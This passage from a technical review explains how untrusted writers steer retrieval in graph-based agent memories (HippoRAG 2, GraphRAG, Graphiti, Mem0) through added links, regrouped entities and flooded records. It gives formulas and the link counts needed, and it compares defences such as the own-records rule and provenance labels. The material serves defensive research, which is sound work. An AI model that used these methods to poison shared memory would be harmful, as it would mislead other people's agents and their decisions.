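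Most published safeguards concern where a write goes. Zep's *Adding Fact Triples*, which covers Graphiti, tells developers to take the namespace from authenticated application data and never from an untrusted request. This keeps outsiders out of other people's graphs, but it doesn't limit which entities a permitted writer can connect in a shared graph. Zep has also stopped letting callers choose a new fact's identifier, partly because a chosen identifier could overwrite an unrelated link.

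Ordinary users presumably reach such functions only through the developer's application, which may not expose them. Agents and tools often have wider access. In the code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, the tools shared a database session with no per-user permissions, so any authenticated session could change the graph. Making that connection read-only closes this route, but an attacker could still use the process that imports data into the graph. The researchers judged from public documentation that four other code-analysis platforms had similar weaknesses to varying degrees, but did not attack them.

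*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, observes that multi-agent frameworks have long used shared state as a form of memory, but access control for shared writes has only recently become a central design concern. These sources show that common software lets untrusted parties write links, but none of them counts how many deployed memories allow it.

Given the revised text-only results, such a count would also miss much of the exposure, because a memory that extracts links from text gives some control over its links to everyone whose messages, web pages or tool outputs it stores. Even after disabling direct link writes, an operator still has to determine whose text enters the graph and whether the links extracted from it can affect another person's search.

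## Which retrieval methods can be steered

Fei and colleagues classified ten selectors from five memory systems by reading their code, then attacked each one. An untrusted writer could steer five of them through the graph. One of the other five ranks facts by their position in the graph, so a selector can rely heavily on structure and still resist steering.

### When a new link changes the result

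Adding links changes the top-*k* only if a record outside it overtakes one inside it. Let *s*(*i*) be the score of a selected record, *s*(*j*) the score of an unselected one, and Δ the change that the new links make to each score. The result changes if, for some such pair,

Δ(*j*) − Δ(*i*) > *s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*).

The right side is the margin by which record *i* leads record *j*. The attacker can overcome it by raising *j*'s score, lowering *i*'s, or both. Even a small change in the difference between the scores is enough if it exceeds the margin, but shifting both scores equally has no effect, however large the shift.

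Many selectors start from a score based on the text and add a bonus based on the graph:

score = *f*(content) + *g*(structure), with 0 ≤ *g* ≤ *g*ₘₐₓ.

If the text alone decides which records are candidates, links can change the top-*k* only if *g*ₘₐₓ is at least the gap in *f* between the last selected record and the next one. Suppose these two records score 0.80 and 0.74 on their text, a gap of 0.06. No number of links can reverse their order if the graph can add at most 0.05, but a few links might if it can add 0.10.

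Fei and colleagues call a selector *exposed* if links or a size limit can affect which records become candidates, or if the graph's contribution keeps growing as a writer adds links. They call all other selectors *closed*, although a writer may still be able to steer a closed selector on questions where the leading records are nearly tied.

### How links move PageRank scores

In Personalized PageRank, the score of node *i* is

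π(*i*) = α *r*(*i*) + (1 − α) Σ π(*j*) · *w*(*j*, *i*) / str(*j*).

The sum runs over the neighbours *j* of node *i*. As before, α is the probability that the walker jumps back to the start. *w*(*j*, *i*) is the weight of the link between *j* and *i*, and str(*j*) is the total weight of *j*'s links. *r*(*i*) is the share of jumps that land on *i*, and the nodes that receive these jumps are called *seeds*.

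The first term, the restart part of the score, depends on how the query matches the store, so no link can lower it. Links can change the second term, the walk part. A new link on node *j* increases str(*j*), so each of *j*'s existing neighbours receives a smaller share of *j*'s probability, and the new neighbour receives the difference.

The losses matter as well as the gains when predicting which selections will change. In one test, the attacker linked the seeds to an entity instead of a record, which spread the gain over all the records attached to that entity. Counting both gains and losses predicted the changes fairly well (an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90), while counting only the gains gave an AUC of 0.62 to 0.72.

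The prediction is accurate for links to a single record. Fei and colleagues built a new HippoRAG 2 graph and recorded their predictions for 732 questions before attacking it. They predicted that links of weight 1 would change 34.2% of the selections, and 35.5% changed. For links of weight 120, they predicted 91.0% and observed 94.4%. The predictions are slightly low because they leave out cases where the walker returns from the target to a seed and takes the new link again.

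Very heavy links add little to the attack. In the question described earlier, the wrong record needed 0.00076 of probability to enter the top five, and links of weight 1 already diverted 0.00079. Links of unlimited weight would divert at most half of the seeds' combined probability, or 0.5 × (4 × 0.001 + 0.012) = 0.008 before return trips, which is about ten times what the attacker needed. On the four other test graphs, the share of changed selections levelled off at a weight of about 16, and between 2% and 12% of selections stayed the same even at weight 120.

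### Whether links can displace a seeded record

The first version of the paper argued that links could not displace a record that is a seed. If α is 0.5 and the walk starts equally often from each of five seeds, *r* is 0.2 for each, and restarts alone give each seed a score of at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A new link on a seed with a score of 0.10 can divert at most 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, however heavy the link is. A wrong record that gains 0.05 from one seed therefore cannot overtake a seed with at least 0.10.

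But the attacker can link all five seeds to the same wrong record. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the same formula. Suppose that the new links outweigh all others, so the walker always steps from a seed to the wrong record, and from there back to one of the five seeds with equal probability. If each seed scores *a* and the wrong record scores *b*, then

*b* = 0.5 × 5*a* = 2.5*a*

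*a* = 0.10 + 0.5 × *b*/5 = 0.10 + 0.1*b*.

The solution is *a* = 2/15 (about 0.13) and *b* = 1/3 (about 0.33). As a check, five seeds at 2/15 and one record at 1/3 add up to one. The wrong record now scores two and a half times as much as each seed.

Whether a seeded record drops out of the results depends on how many of the seeds are records. If all five are, and *k* is 5, the wrong record displaces one of them. If one seed is a record and the other four are entities, the seeded record falls to second place, but no set of links could push it out of the top five. The seeds' scores always total at least 0.5, which leaves too little for five other records to score more than 0.10 each. The original claim therefore holds only in some cases, and the revised paper no longer makes it.

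In practice, records get much less protection than this example suggests. HippoRAG 2 uses at most five phrases as seeds and multiplies the weights of its passage seeds by 0.05. In the question above, four of the five phrases had scores of about 0.001. The part of a score that comes from restarts can't exceed the whole score, so each of those four phrases received at most 0.002 of the jumps, a hundredth of the share in the example.

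Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues chose the factor of 0.05 because it gave the best retrieval. On their MuSiQue development questions, the top five passages included 80.5% of the needed passages at 0.05 and 77.9% at 0.5. A factor of 0.5 would raise each passage's guaranteed score and leave less probability on the phrases, where links can divert it. This might make steering harder, but neither paper tests it.

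The guarantee also covers only attacks that use links. HippoRAG 2 divides a phrase's starting weight among the passages that mention it, so an attacker can reduce the existing passages' share by writing more passages that mention the phrase.

The measurements support the weaker claim that links can bring in a wrong record much more easily than they can push out the right one. On LoCoMo, heavy links to one wrong record changed the selection for 690 of 694 questions. The correct record was still in the top five for 50.1% of questions, compared with about 59% without the attack.

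### Ten selectors compared

| System | Selector | Class | What the attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Personalized PageRank | exposed | changed 88–98% of selections at weight 120 |
| HippoRAG 2 | vector search, when no triple passes the filter | closed | no change |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | community summaries | exposed | moved 94–98% of entities once the links reached the predicted number |
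| Microsoft GraphRAG | local search, by number of links | exposed | one link brought in a wrong passage for 63% of questions |
| Graphiti | number of mentions | exposed | pushed out the correct fact for 83% of 162 chosen questions |
| Graphiti | distance from a central node | closed | changed 0 of 430 selections |
| Graphiti | reciprocal rank fusion | closed | changed 0 of 135 selections |
| Mem0 | vector search | closed | no change |
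| Mem0 | graph search | exposed | pushed out the correct relation for half of the targets after 100 links |
| LightRAG | passages of matching entities | closed | changed 0 of 36 selections |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the exposed selectors by risk. The Graphiti percentage, for example, comes from the favourable subset of 162 questions described earlier.

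### Moving an entity into another group

Microsoft's GraphRAG answers broad questions from summaries of groups of entities. It forms the groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for a division with high *modularity*, meaning that more links fall within groups than expected by chance. An attacker can therefore change which summary an agent reads by moving an entity into another group.

Suppose an entity has links of total weight *k*ₐ to the rest of its own group and *k*ᵦ to another group. A writer adds *W* links between the entity and the other group. In a large graph with many small groups, moving the entity raises modularity roughly when

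*k*ᵦ + *W* > *k*ₐ.

The exact condition also corrects for group size. The links may merge the two groups before the entity would have moved alone. In tests on two graphs, the median number of links needed for either change was at most two.

Fei and colleagues also steered retrieval through ordinary conversation. In one LoCoMo dialogue, Sam tells Evan, "Apparently Prius and cabin go hand in hand now." Graphiti extracts a link between the Prius and the cabin, and the Leiden clustering algorithm then moves the Prius from a group of 60 entities to a group of three. When Evan asks about the car, the agent gets the wrong group's summary. In tests on 60 target entities, adding one conversational turn moved about a quarter of them to a different group, and adding three turns moved half.

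These changes had little measurable effect on the answers. Six links from the relevant entity to a wrong group reduced the share of questions for which the agent saw the right group from 84.5% to 51.3%, but accuracy fell only from 10.7% to 10.4%. So few answers were correct to begin with that the test could hardly have detected much harm. In the first version of the paper, an attack on 38 chosen targets produced 27 harmful results. This shows that a wrong summary can mislead an agent, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen, because the targets were hand-picked.

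Fei and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm to form the groups in these experiments, even when Graphiti had extracted the graph. Graphiti itself forms groups by label propagation, as Rasmussen and colleagues explain, and Fei and colleagues did not test that algorithm. Graphiti groups a new entity with its neighbours, so a writer who supplies most of the entity's links could probably choose its group.

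### Counts and size limits

The other exposed selectors don't use a random walk or look for groups. GraphRAG's local search collects the passages attached to the entities in a question. For each entity, it ranks them by the number of links that cite them and adds them to the prompt until it reaches a length limit. If a wrong passage has *c* links and the last passage to fit has *b*, a writer who adds *R* links gets the wrong passage in when

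*c* + *R* > *b*.

In 1,116 tests, the wrong passage entered in 99.9% of the cases where *c* + *R* was greater than *b* and in none where it was less. In ties, it entered 36.1% of the time, depending on the order of the passages. The link count has no upper bound, so a writer with enough links can overcome any lead.

A size limit makes Mem0's graph search vulnerable. The search finds entities similar to those in the question, collects up to 100 of their relations and ranks these by keyword. An attacker's new relations can therefore crowd the correct one out of the 100 before the ranking begins. Fei and colleagues tested this on 120 relations from three LoCoMo conversations. When the total stayed within the limit, a correct relation disappeared only when one of the attacker's relations appeared in the results. Once the attacker had added 100 relations, half of the correct ones were lost.

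Mem0 is exposed in the step before its final keyword ranking. The ranking itself ignores links, so a developer who checks only how a system scores its candidates would miss the exposure.

### Selectors that resisted the attack

Graphiti can rank facts by their distance from a central node, such as a person called Kendra in Zep's documentation. An attacker could move a fact up this ranking by linking it to the central node, but the link can't add a fact to the candidates, because vector and keyword search choose those first. It also can't bring a fact closer than one step away.

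The test used the user as the central node, as Zep's memory does. For 392 of the 430 questions, all the candidate facts were already one step from the user, so a link could not bring any of them closer. Adding ten links changed no top-ten list. In an earlier test, links could reorder Graphiti's results, but they displaced no record in any of the 28 cases.

Fei and colleagues only tested searches centred on the user, so this result may not apply to other central nodes. If the search were centred on Kendra, some candidates might be one step away and others three, and a new link could move a fact up the list. The graph's contribution would still be bounded, but the bound might exceed the gap between two facts with similar text.

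Reciprocal rank fusion is closed because it combines two text searches and doesn't use the graph. Fei and colleagues tested only the default combination of vector and keyword search. In 135 cases from nine conversations, the added links changed neither the ten selected facts nor their order. But if a developer also turns on Graphiti's expansion along links, new links can add candidates, and the selector would then count as exposed under Fei and colleagues' criteria.

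LightRAG selects passages through the entities they mention. A new link adds only the passages it cites to the candidates. The link's own text is retrieved with them, so a provenance check can identify the link's author.

The sample sizes also limit what these zeros show. If the cases were independent, no changes in 430 trials would rule out a true change rate above about 0.7% with 95% confidence. For LightRAG's 36 trials, the limit is about 8%. Questions from the same conversation share a graph, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The code is stronger evidence because it shows why links have no effect. The tests mainly confirm that the researchers read the code correctly.

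Reading a selector's code is less useful when the selector learns its scoring rule from data. A graph neural network, for example, can combine text and links in ways with no obvious upper bound. Fei and colleagues leave such selectors to future work.

A closed selector also offers no protection against changes made before it runs, such as the expired facts in the contradiction attack on Graphiti.

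### Link spam and TrustRank

Web search had a similar problem two decades ago. Google search originally used PageRank, according to *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*. Site owners exploited it with *link farms*, groups of pages that link to one another and to the page they promote.

In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed *TrustRank* as a defence. The walk restarts only at pages that people have checked, instead of anywhere on the web, and trust spreads along links from those pages. A link farm can therefore pass on only the probability that its own pages receive. This works as long as good pages seldom link to spam, which is reasonable to assume when only a page's owner can edit its links.

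In a shared graph memory, a writer can add a link from somebody else's entity. Restarting the walk at trusted nodes doesn't help much, because an attacker's links start at those nodes and pass their trust on to other nodes.

Fei and colleagues tested a version of TrustRank on 665 LoCoMo questions, with half of the restart probability on nodes that the victim had written. Without an attack, the share of needed records in the top five fell from 39.5% to 21.2%. When the attacker linked to a wrong record, the correct one reached the top five for 26.6% of questions, compared with 50.5% without the defence. These conversations are a hard case for the method because many of the questions depend on the other speaker. A store in which trusted writers supply nearly everything might lose less, but the attack links would still be in the graph.

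### Closed to links but open to other leaks

A retrieval method that resists steering by links can still leak information about hidden records through the results it selects. Graphiti's rank fusion passed the link test, but its keyword search may still count words in hidden records. Vector search can reveal that hidden matches exist by returning a shorter list if the system removes hidden records only after ranking.

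Post-filtering also lets text steer a closed selector, because an outsider's records can displace trusted ones before being filtered out.

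## Choosing only from trusted records

An untrusted link can steer an agent only if the selector counts it, so the obvious defence is to rank the records without it. Fei and colleagues proposed a method for this, AuthSelect, in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they replaced it with the *own-records rule*, which depends on who wrote each link and doesn't require judging whether that writer is trustworthy.

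### Running the selector twice

AuthSelect has five steps:

1. Run the normal selector on the whole memory, and let the model answer from the result.
2. Remove every untrusted structural write, which leaves the trusted subgraph *M*ₜ.
3. Run the same selector on *M*ₜ with the same query, and let the model answer again.
4. Compare the two answers.
5. If they agree, return the answer. If they differ, return the one based on *M*ₜ, or ask the user to confirm before acting.

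In the claims office, the first run favours the outdated settlement guideline because of the compromised tool's link. The second run ignores that link and finds the current guideline. If the two guidelines set different payout limits, the answers differ, and the agent either uses the current limit or asks the officer.

Comparing answers instead of lists of records avoids many needless alarms, because links change the selection far more often than they change the answer. The comparison requires a second search and a second answer, which add delay. It is also reliable only if the model answers the same input the same way each time. Fei and colleagues ran their model at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly repeatable. At higher temperatures, two answers could differ by chance.

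Only the second run protects the agent. A system that always answered from *M*ₜ would be just as safe and would need only one run. The first run is useful mainly because a difference between the answers can alert the operator to tampering.

### Why the label belongs to the write

Step 2 requires a trust label for every link, and that label has to be based on who wrote the link. If it were based on the two items the link connects, the compromised tool's link would look trustworthy, because "water damage" and the guideline both come from the office.

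Merged entities make this worse. When the system merges an untrusted mention into a trusted entity, the entity has sources of both kinds but gets only one label. A cautious policy uses the lowest label among the sources, and a lenient policy uses the highest. Fei and colleagues tested both against attacks that tried to pass off untrusted links as trusted through a merge:

| Attack | Cautious entity label: over-blocking | Lenient entity label: harmful answers | Label on the write: harmful answers |
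|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 86.5% | 5.8% | 0 |
| Links added by hand | 100% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Links added by hand, adapted to the defence | 100% | 3.8% | 0 |

The lenient policy did no better than no defence. The last two rows show how the policies treat such links, but not that an attacker could create them, because HippoRAG 2's own synonym detector never created any. The detector did respond to the text attack, but that attack needed a passage that could itself appear in the results, where a provenance check would find it.

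### Defences that judge records after retrieval

The first version of the paper compared AuthSelect with three defences that examine records only after the selector has chosen them. The comparison used 615 trials, produced by repeating a smaller set of questions with three random seeds.

| Defence | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.37% |
| Bayesian trust scores for writers | 5.37% |
| Consensus check between records | 5.37% |
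| Reranking by provenance | 7.8% |
| AuthSelect | 0 |

Trust scores and the consensus check left 33 harmful answers, the same number as with no defence. Reranking left 48, perhaps because it pushed down records that the model needed. Fei and colleagues also cite Karunanidhi's *Utility Under Attack*, which found that weighting the ranking by provenance made no measurable difference in a flat memory.

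AuthSelect's zero depends heavily on how the test defined untrusted links. Every link added after a certain snapshot counted as untrusted, and those were the attacker's links. The second run therefore searched the graph as it was before the attack, so it was almost bound to give the original answer. The experiment shows that removing the right links works, but not whether a real system could identify them.

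The comparison was also somewhat unfair to trust scores. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that raises an agent's score for consistent writes and lowers it for contradictions, flagged content or sudden bursts of activity. The system also blocks agents from writing or deleting once their score falls below 0.3. Fei and colleagues tested only a version that scores records after selection, so they did not measure the effect of blocking writes.

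Blocking might not have helped much. In one of Bhardwaj's tests, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for another 100. Its score ended at 0.249, just below the threshold, so most of the bad writes would probably have gone through. A steering attack may need only six links, and they don't have to contradict anything.

The consensus check was modelled on *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the published defence that failed against the contradiction attack on Graphiti. *A-MemGuard* has the model reason from each retrieved memory separately, reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, and discards memories whose chains differ too much from the rest. It also keeps the discarded chains as "lessons" and checks later plans against them.

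Choosing only from trusted records works well when the bad memory is among those retrieved. In tests on an agent that handles health records, the attack's success rate at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Its final success rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the search method.

Steering is a different problem. If *M*ᵣ is the set of retrieved memories, A-MemGuard keeps

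*M*ᵥ = {*m* in *M*ᵣ : the divergence of *m* is at most τ},

where τ is a fixed threshold. *M*ᵥ can only be *M*ᵣ or a part of it. If the attacker's links have pushed the correct record from fifth place to sixth and *k* is 5, no judgement about the first five will bring it back. Fei and colleagues ran the original A-MemGuard code on 60 cases of hidden steering, and it fixed none.

Consensus also works only when most records are honest, and Wei and colleagues assume they are. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another, because the honest records then become the outliers.

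A check could instead discard retrieved records that are close to an untrusted link and replace them with records from further down the ranking. In the revised paper, Fei and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo and gave the check an exact list of the attack's links. When the links pointed to one wrong record, discarding only the records they touched slightly raised the share of questions with the correct record in the top five, from 50.1% to 54.2%.

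Extending the check by one more step sharply reduced the figure, to 16.9%. The attacker's links start at the entities in the question, so the records nearest those links include the ones the user needs. An attacker can therefore use this defence to remove the correct record.

### Other ways to keep untrusted links out of the ranking

The first version of the paper argued that recovering a displaced record requires changing the input to selection and running the selector again. That is true once the wrong records have been chosen, but a system can also prevent the untrusted links from counting in the first run. The revised paper compares several ways of doing this, again on LoCoMo, with one speaker as the user and the other as the attacker:

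| Defence | Correct record in top five, links to one wrong record | Correct record in top five, links to an entity of the correct record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 47.2% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Ignore all of the other speaker's links | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Own-records rule | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Delete exactly the attacker's links | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The last row comes from a separate run. It is an ideal that no real system could rely on, because it requires knowing which links are part of an attack.

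Refusing the other speaker's writes stops the steering, but it also removes text that the user needs. The agent then finds the correct record less often than it would under attack with no defence. Refusing only direct link writes keeps the text, but this is no longer enough because HippoRAG 2 can extract harmful links from ordinary passages.

The third row is close to what AuthSelect's second run would do if the system labelled everything from the other speaker as untrusted. The attack then has no effect, but the correct record is in the top five for only 47.8% of questions, which is slightly worse than having no defence against the first attack. Many of the deleted links were useful, so a single trusted-or-untrusted label for each writer is too crude for a conversation between two people.

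The own-records rule applies to individual links. When the selector runs for one user, a link written by somebody else counts only if it connects to one of that writer's own records. The compromised tool's link from "water damage" to the office's old guideline doesn't connect to anything the tool wrote, so the walk skips it. If the tool stores an inspection report and links it to "water damage", that link counts. The tool can then make its own report easier to find, but it can't directly promote somebody else's record.

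This rule requires knowing who wrote every link and every change to an existing item. In the Graphiti tests, Fei and colleagues counted a repeated mention only if the victim or the fact's original writer had made it, and treated expired facts the same way. Of the 66 correct answers at risk in each Graphiti attack, only one still became wrong. The rule also prevented all 22 misdirected transfers in the ledger test and all 14 in the test with several agents.

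A developer can also choose a selector that finds candidates by their text alone, such as plain vector search. This needs no trust labels for links, but the selector can't follow links to useful records that don't resemble the question.

Some designs fall in between. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes a common format for memory systems, with a search that merges lists from several stores and then gives a small bonus to records linked to others in the merged list. The bonus cannot bring in new records. If two records are *h* links apart, it multiplies the score by

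1 + 0.1 / (1 + *h*).

This adds 5% to the scores of directly linked records, which is enough to change the ranking because neighbouring scores are very close. Each list contributes 1/(60 + rank) to a record's score. With a single list, a sixth-place record that gets the bonus scores 1.05/66 = 0.01591, just above the third-place record's 1/63 = 0.01587. If the system applies the bonus before cutting the list to the top five, a link could still push a trusted record out.

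Using several independent stores also gives some protection. In Munirathinam's test with two honest stores and one malicious store, merging results by rank kept every correct record in the top five. Merging by each record's highest score from any store let the attacker fill 80% of the places. The honest stores returned the correct records at the top by design, so the experiment tests the two merging rules under favourable conditions. It also assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the stores.

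### Attackers who know the rule

Under the own-records rule, an attacker can still influence the walk through records of its own. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this influence for Personalized PageRank. Let *A* be the attacker's records that the new links touch, and let ω(*A*) and ω′(*A*) be their combined scores before and after the attack, counting only walks that start outside the attacker's records. If the starting weights outside those records stay the same, the scores of everyone else's records change by a total of at most

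(2/α) · (ω(*A*) + ω′(*A*)).

With HippoRAG 2's α of 0.5, the total change is at most four times the sum of the two scores. This limit is useful when the selected records have a clear lead but gives little protection in a near tie. In the earlier HotpotQA question, the last selected record led the next by at most 0.00076, so the proof no longer rules out a hidden change once ω(*A*) and ω′(*A*) add up to 0.00019.

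The attacker's main remaining option is *silencing*, or attaching many new records to the entities in the question. The walk enters these records and returns to the entities, so less of it reaches the records that the user needs. The experiments suggest that, as the number of new records grows without limit, silencing would push the correct record out of the top five for 9.7% of the LoCoMo questions. For about three quarters of those questions, the results would also contain one of the attacker's earlier messages, which a provenance check could detect.

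Reaching that limit took thousands of new records, more than the whole conversation contained. With up to 1,024 records, an attacker that chose the best entities for each question displaced the correct record without its own records appearing in the results for at most 9.5% of questions. The limit depends only on the clean graph, so an operator can calculate in advance which questions are vulnerable to silencing.

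Smaller attacks tend to be visible. On 52 HotpotQA questions, three attackers that used only links designed to evade the rule caused one harmful answer in total. Another attacker linked in its own record and caused harm in 5 of 25 trials, but that record was in the model's input every time.

A simpler version of the rule, which filters only the links, was vulnerable to attackers who write only text. With 20 passages for each entity in the question, these attackers made hidden changes to 26.5% of selections when there was no defence and 62.0% when only the links were filtered. HippoRAG 2 also starts walks from passages that match the query, so the attacker's passages could pass probability to their neighbours through permitted links and reduce the starting weight of the victim's passages.

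The full rule closes both routes. A walk that starts at another writer's record ends there, and untrusted passages no longer affect how the system divides an entity's starting weight. Hidden changes fell to 8.0%, and none of them displaced the correct record. Fei and colleagues designed these additions after seeing the attack on 200 questions and tested them on 200 others, so the result doesn't come from fitting the rule to the test questions. But a developer who implements only the link filter could make the problem worse.

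### When labels are missing or wrong

AuthSelect is very sensitive to missing labels. Fei and colleagues found harmful answers in 3.5% of cases when the system identified 60% of the untrusted writes, 1.6% when it identified 95%, and none when it identified all of them. The rate without a defence was 5.37% in the main test, so a substantial part of the harm remained even when the system missed only 5% of the untrusted writes.

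An attack can succeed even if the system misses only one of its links. The attack links in the first version of the paper had weights of 60 to 120, while the existing links of a typical node had a total weight of about 4. A single missed link of weight 60 therefore carries 60/64, or 94%, of the probability that flows out of the node. If an attack uses six links and the system misses each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of attacks.

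The paper's formal model is stricter than its main tests, because it gives a derived item the lowest label among everything that contributed to it, including sources several steps back. The main tests only deleted the links added after the snapshot. Fei and colleagues suggest that a deployed system use a label for the source channel instead, but that label must still be preserved through every summary and merge.

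Summaries often keep a claim but lose the information about its source that would determine how the agent may use it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this "authority collapse". Suppose a web page says that the office has doubled its payout limit. The agent summarises the page and saves the summary under its own name. In a later check, the summary appears to be a note from an authenticated agent.

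*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how harmful this can be. Attacks using memories that Qwen2.5-14B had summarised succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic cases. In a separate set based on records of agent runs, 51.8% of attacks still succeeded after a filter had examined the content. The paper proposes keeping the source label outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it. A memory from an external source can then inform the agent, but can't by itself authorise a purchase or a password change.

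Digital signatures alone don't solve the problem, because the agent really did write the summary. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a record of which earlier entries influenced each new one. Each influence has an estimated strength between 0 and 1. If every step from an external source to a summary is stronger than a threshold, the summary inherits the untrusted label, and the system refuses sensitive actions based on it.

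This method can lose the untrusted label in long chains of summaries. In one test, the estimated strength was 0.9 at the first step and fell by 30% at each later step, reaching 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.30, the label is therefore lost in the fifth round of summarising. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five steps, but a lower threshold will probably also attach the label to more entries that took little from the external source.

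MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack in its main test, while signatures alone stopped one. The test used scripted attacks without calling a real language model, so it shows that the mechanism works when the influence estimates are good enough. The test also doesn't cover steering, because MemLineage checks only the ancestry of retrieved entries.

A cruder method marks everything from a session as untrusted if the agent read even one untrusted page. This is safer, but it would also mark an allergy the user mentioned in that session as untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead identifies which parts of a conversation support each memory and labels the memory accordingly. The accuracy of the labels then depends on how well the system identifies those parts.

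Even imperfect source labels help with cleaning up after an attack. Munirathinam put 30 harmful entries into a memory and tested seven ways of removing them, giving each a combined score for removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64 out of 1, while filters that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. When a memory from a trusted source was correct except for a harmful instruction, no automatic method could remove the instruction without deleting the correct part too.

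Labels also fail if the attacker controls a trusted account. If the office trusts everything from its payment agent and somebody hijacks that agent, AuthSelect keeps the hijacker's links in *M*ₜ and both runs give the same wrong result. The own-records rule is more robust because it restricts every other writer's links, including authenticated colleagues' links. But it lets a user treat chosen writers as equivalent to itself, and a hijacker who takes over one of them avoids the restriction. An attacker with many accounts is also a problem, because the proven limit applies to each writer separately.

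### What memory products enforce now

Zep's *Memory security best practices* describes several controls that act at different points:

| Control in Zep | When it acts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate graphs for users and shared data | before the search | writers who share a graph can still affect one another |
| Restrictions on what an agent's key may write | before storage | a hijacked agent keeps its permitted writes |
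| Filters and access policies based on source | during retrieval | excluded links might still affect the ranking |
| Approval of sensitive actions by the application | after the model proposes an action | the agent may already have read the wrong records |

Separate graphs give the clearest protection against steering, because a selector can't follow links that aren't in the graph it searches. Zep advises developers to keep each user's conversations in that user's own graph. Untrusted text can still enter a personal graph through outside documents or conversations with other people.

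Zep's source filters resemble the label checks that AuthSelect needs. A developer can attach a source and a review status to each document, and Zep copies this information to the facts, entities and summaries derived from it. The developer can then limit a search to approved material. Zep recommends filtering on its servers because, with post-filtering, unapproved results crowd out approved ones.

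However, filtering on the server may not prevent steering. Zep says the filters select eligible items during retrieval, but doesn't specify whether the system still uses excluded items when it follows links or counts mentions. If it does, unapproved facts could affect the order of results even when a search returns only approved ones.

Zep doesn't carry metadata from ordinary chat messages over to the facts derived from them, so developers who need source labels have to add the text another way. The default call for fetching a user's context respects access policies but doesn't accept source filters. Applications can also change the labels, so Zep tells developers to set security labels in their own code and never accept them from the model.

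According to Munirathinam, Mem0 divides memories by user, Letta by agent and Cognee by dataset, and Letta and Cognee don't further divide an agent's or dataset's memories by user. A developer who moves an application from Mem0 to Letta could therefore lose the boundary between users without noticing. Munirathinam's own software can hold a new memory until a person approves it, and until then searches exclude it before ranking. But a reviewer who sees only the text might approve a passage without realising which links the system will extract from it.

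Removing a record should also remove what the system derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a Zep feature that does this for skills, which are procedures an agent learns from earlier jobs. If somebody deletes a job record that supports a skill, the system withdraws the skill from search until it has been repaired. Such safeguards may be uncommon. Fei and colleagues cite a study by Shen, Toyoda and Leung, which found that agent memories failed to enforce revoked permissions at retrieval.

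Zep advises developers to test that their filters exclude forbidden sources. To test for steering as well, a developer could build the graph twice, once without the untrusted sources, and run the same filtered searches on both versions. If the order of the results differs, the excluded material is still affecting the ranking.

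## What the restriction costs in blocked records, delay and usefulness

A selector that ranks only trusted or permitted records will sometimes leave out a record the user needs. It may also be slower, because the system has to check labels or search twice.

The restriction's drawbacks need separate measures. *Over-blocking* means withholding records or answers that were legitimate and useful. *Missed evidence* is the share of needed records that don't reach the model, whatever the cause. *Added delay* is the extra time a request takes because of the restriction.

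Suppose our claims officer needs four records to answer a question. The restriction wrongly removes one, and another ranks too low to make the list. Half of the needed evidence is missing, but the restriction removed only one of the two missing records. A restriction can also over-block and still reduce missed evidence in the same search, because removing forbidden records makes room for needed ones that ranked just below the cut-off.

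### Looking safe by retrieving little

A selector that returns nothing leaks nothing, so judging selectors by leak rate alone favors poor retrieval. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 729 tasks in which an agent writes a message to somebody. The agent's memory holds personal details, only some of which are appropriate to share with the recipient. An agent with no memory revealed an inappropriate detail in 2.9% of tasks, but a language model grader rated only 33.9% of its messages helpful.

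Counting only the messages that are both helpful and free of leaks doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer who looked only at this score would conclude that an agent works best without memory. The agent without memory scored 33.2%, while the five memory systems scored between 22.8% and 30.9% when they ran without a privacy policy.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, instead compare selectors at the same level of usefulness. They go down each ranked list to position *k*\*, the smallest *k* for which

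(needed records among the first *k*) / (all needed records) ≥ 0.8,

and work out what share of the records up to that point is forbidden. If the list ends before it reaches 80%, the selector gets the worst possible score for that question, so returning less can't make it look safer. Some records have no clear status. Wang and colleagues count these once as allowed and once as forbidden, which gives a range instead of a single rate.

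Whether the agent should use a record also depends on the question. In one case, a user asks how the timing of a medicine has changed. The old timings are out of date, but the agent can't answer without them.

### What AuthSelect's figures measured

In the first version of their paper, Fei and colleagues reported that AuthSelect, which selects once from the whole graph and once from its trusted part, had zero over-blocking and added 2% to 3% to the response time. They measured both on clean graphs with no untrusted links, so the trusted part was the whole graph and the two selections matched on every query. In the main attack tests, only the attacker's links were untrusted, so removing them couldn't take anything useful from the user either.

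Even in such favourable tests, not every defence avoids over-blocking. A cruder defence withheld the answer whenever any retrieved record was untrusted. It over-blocked every case in which the attacker had added a passage.

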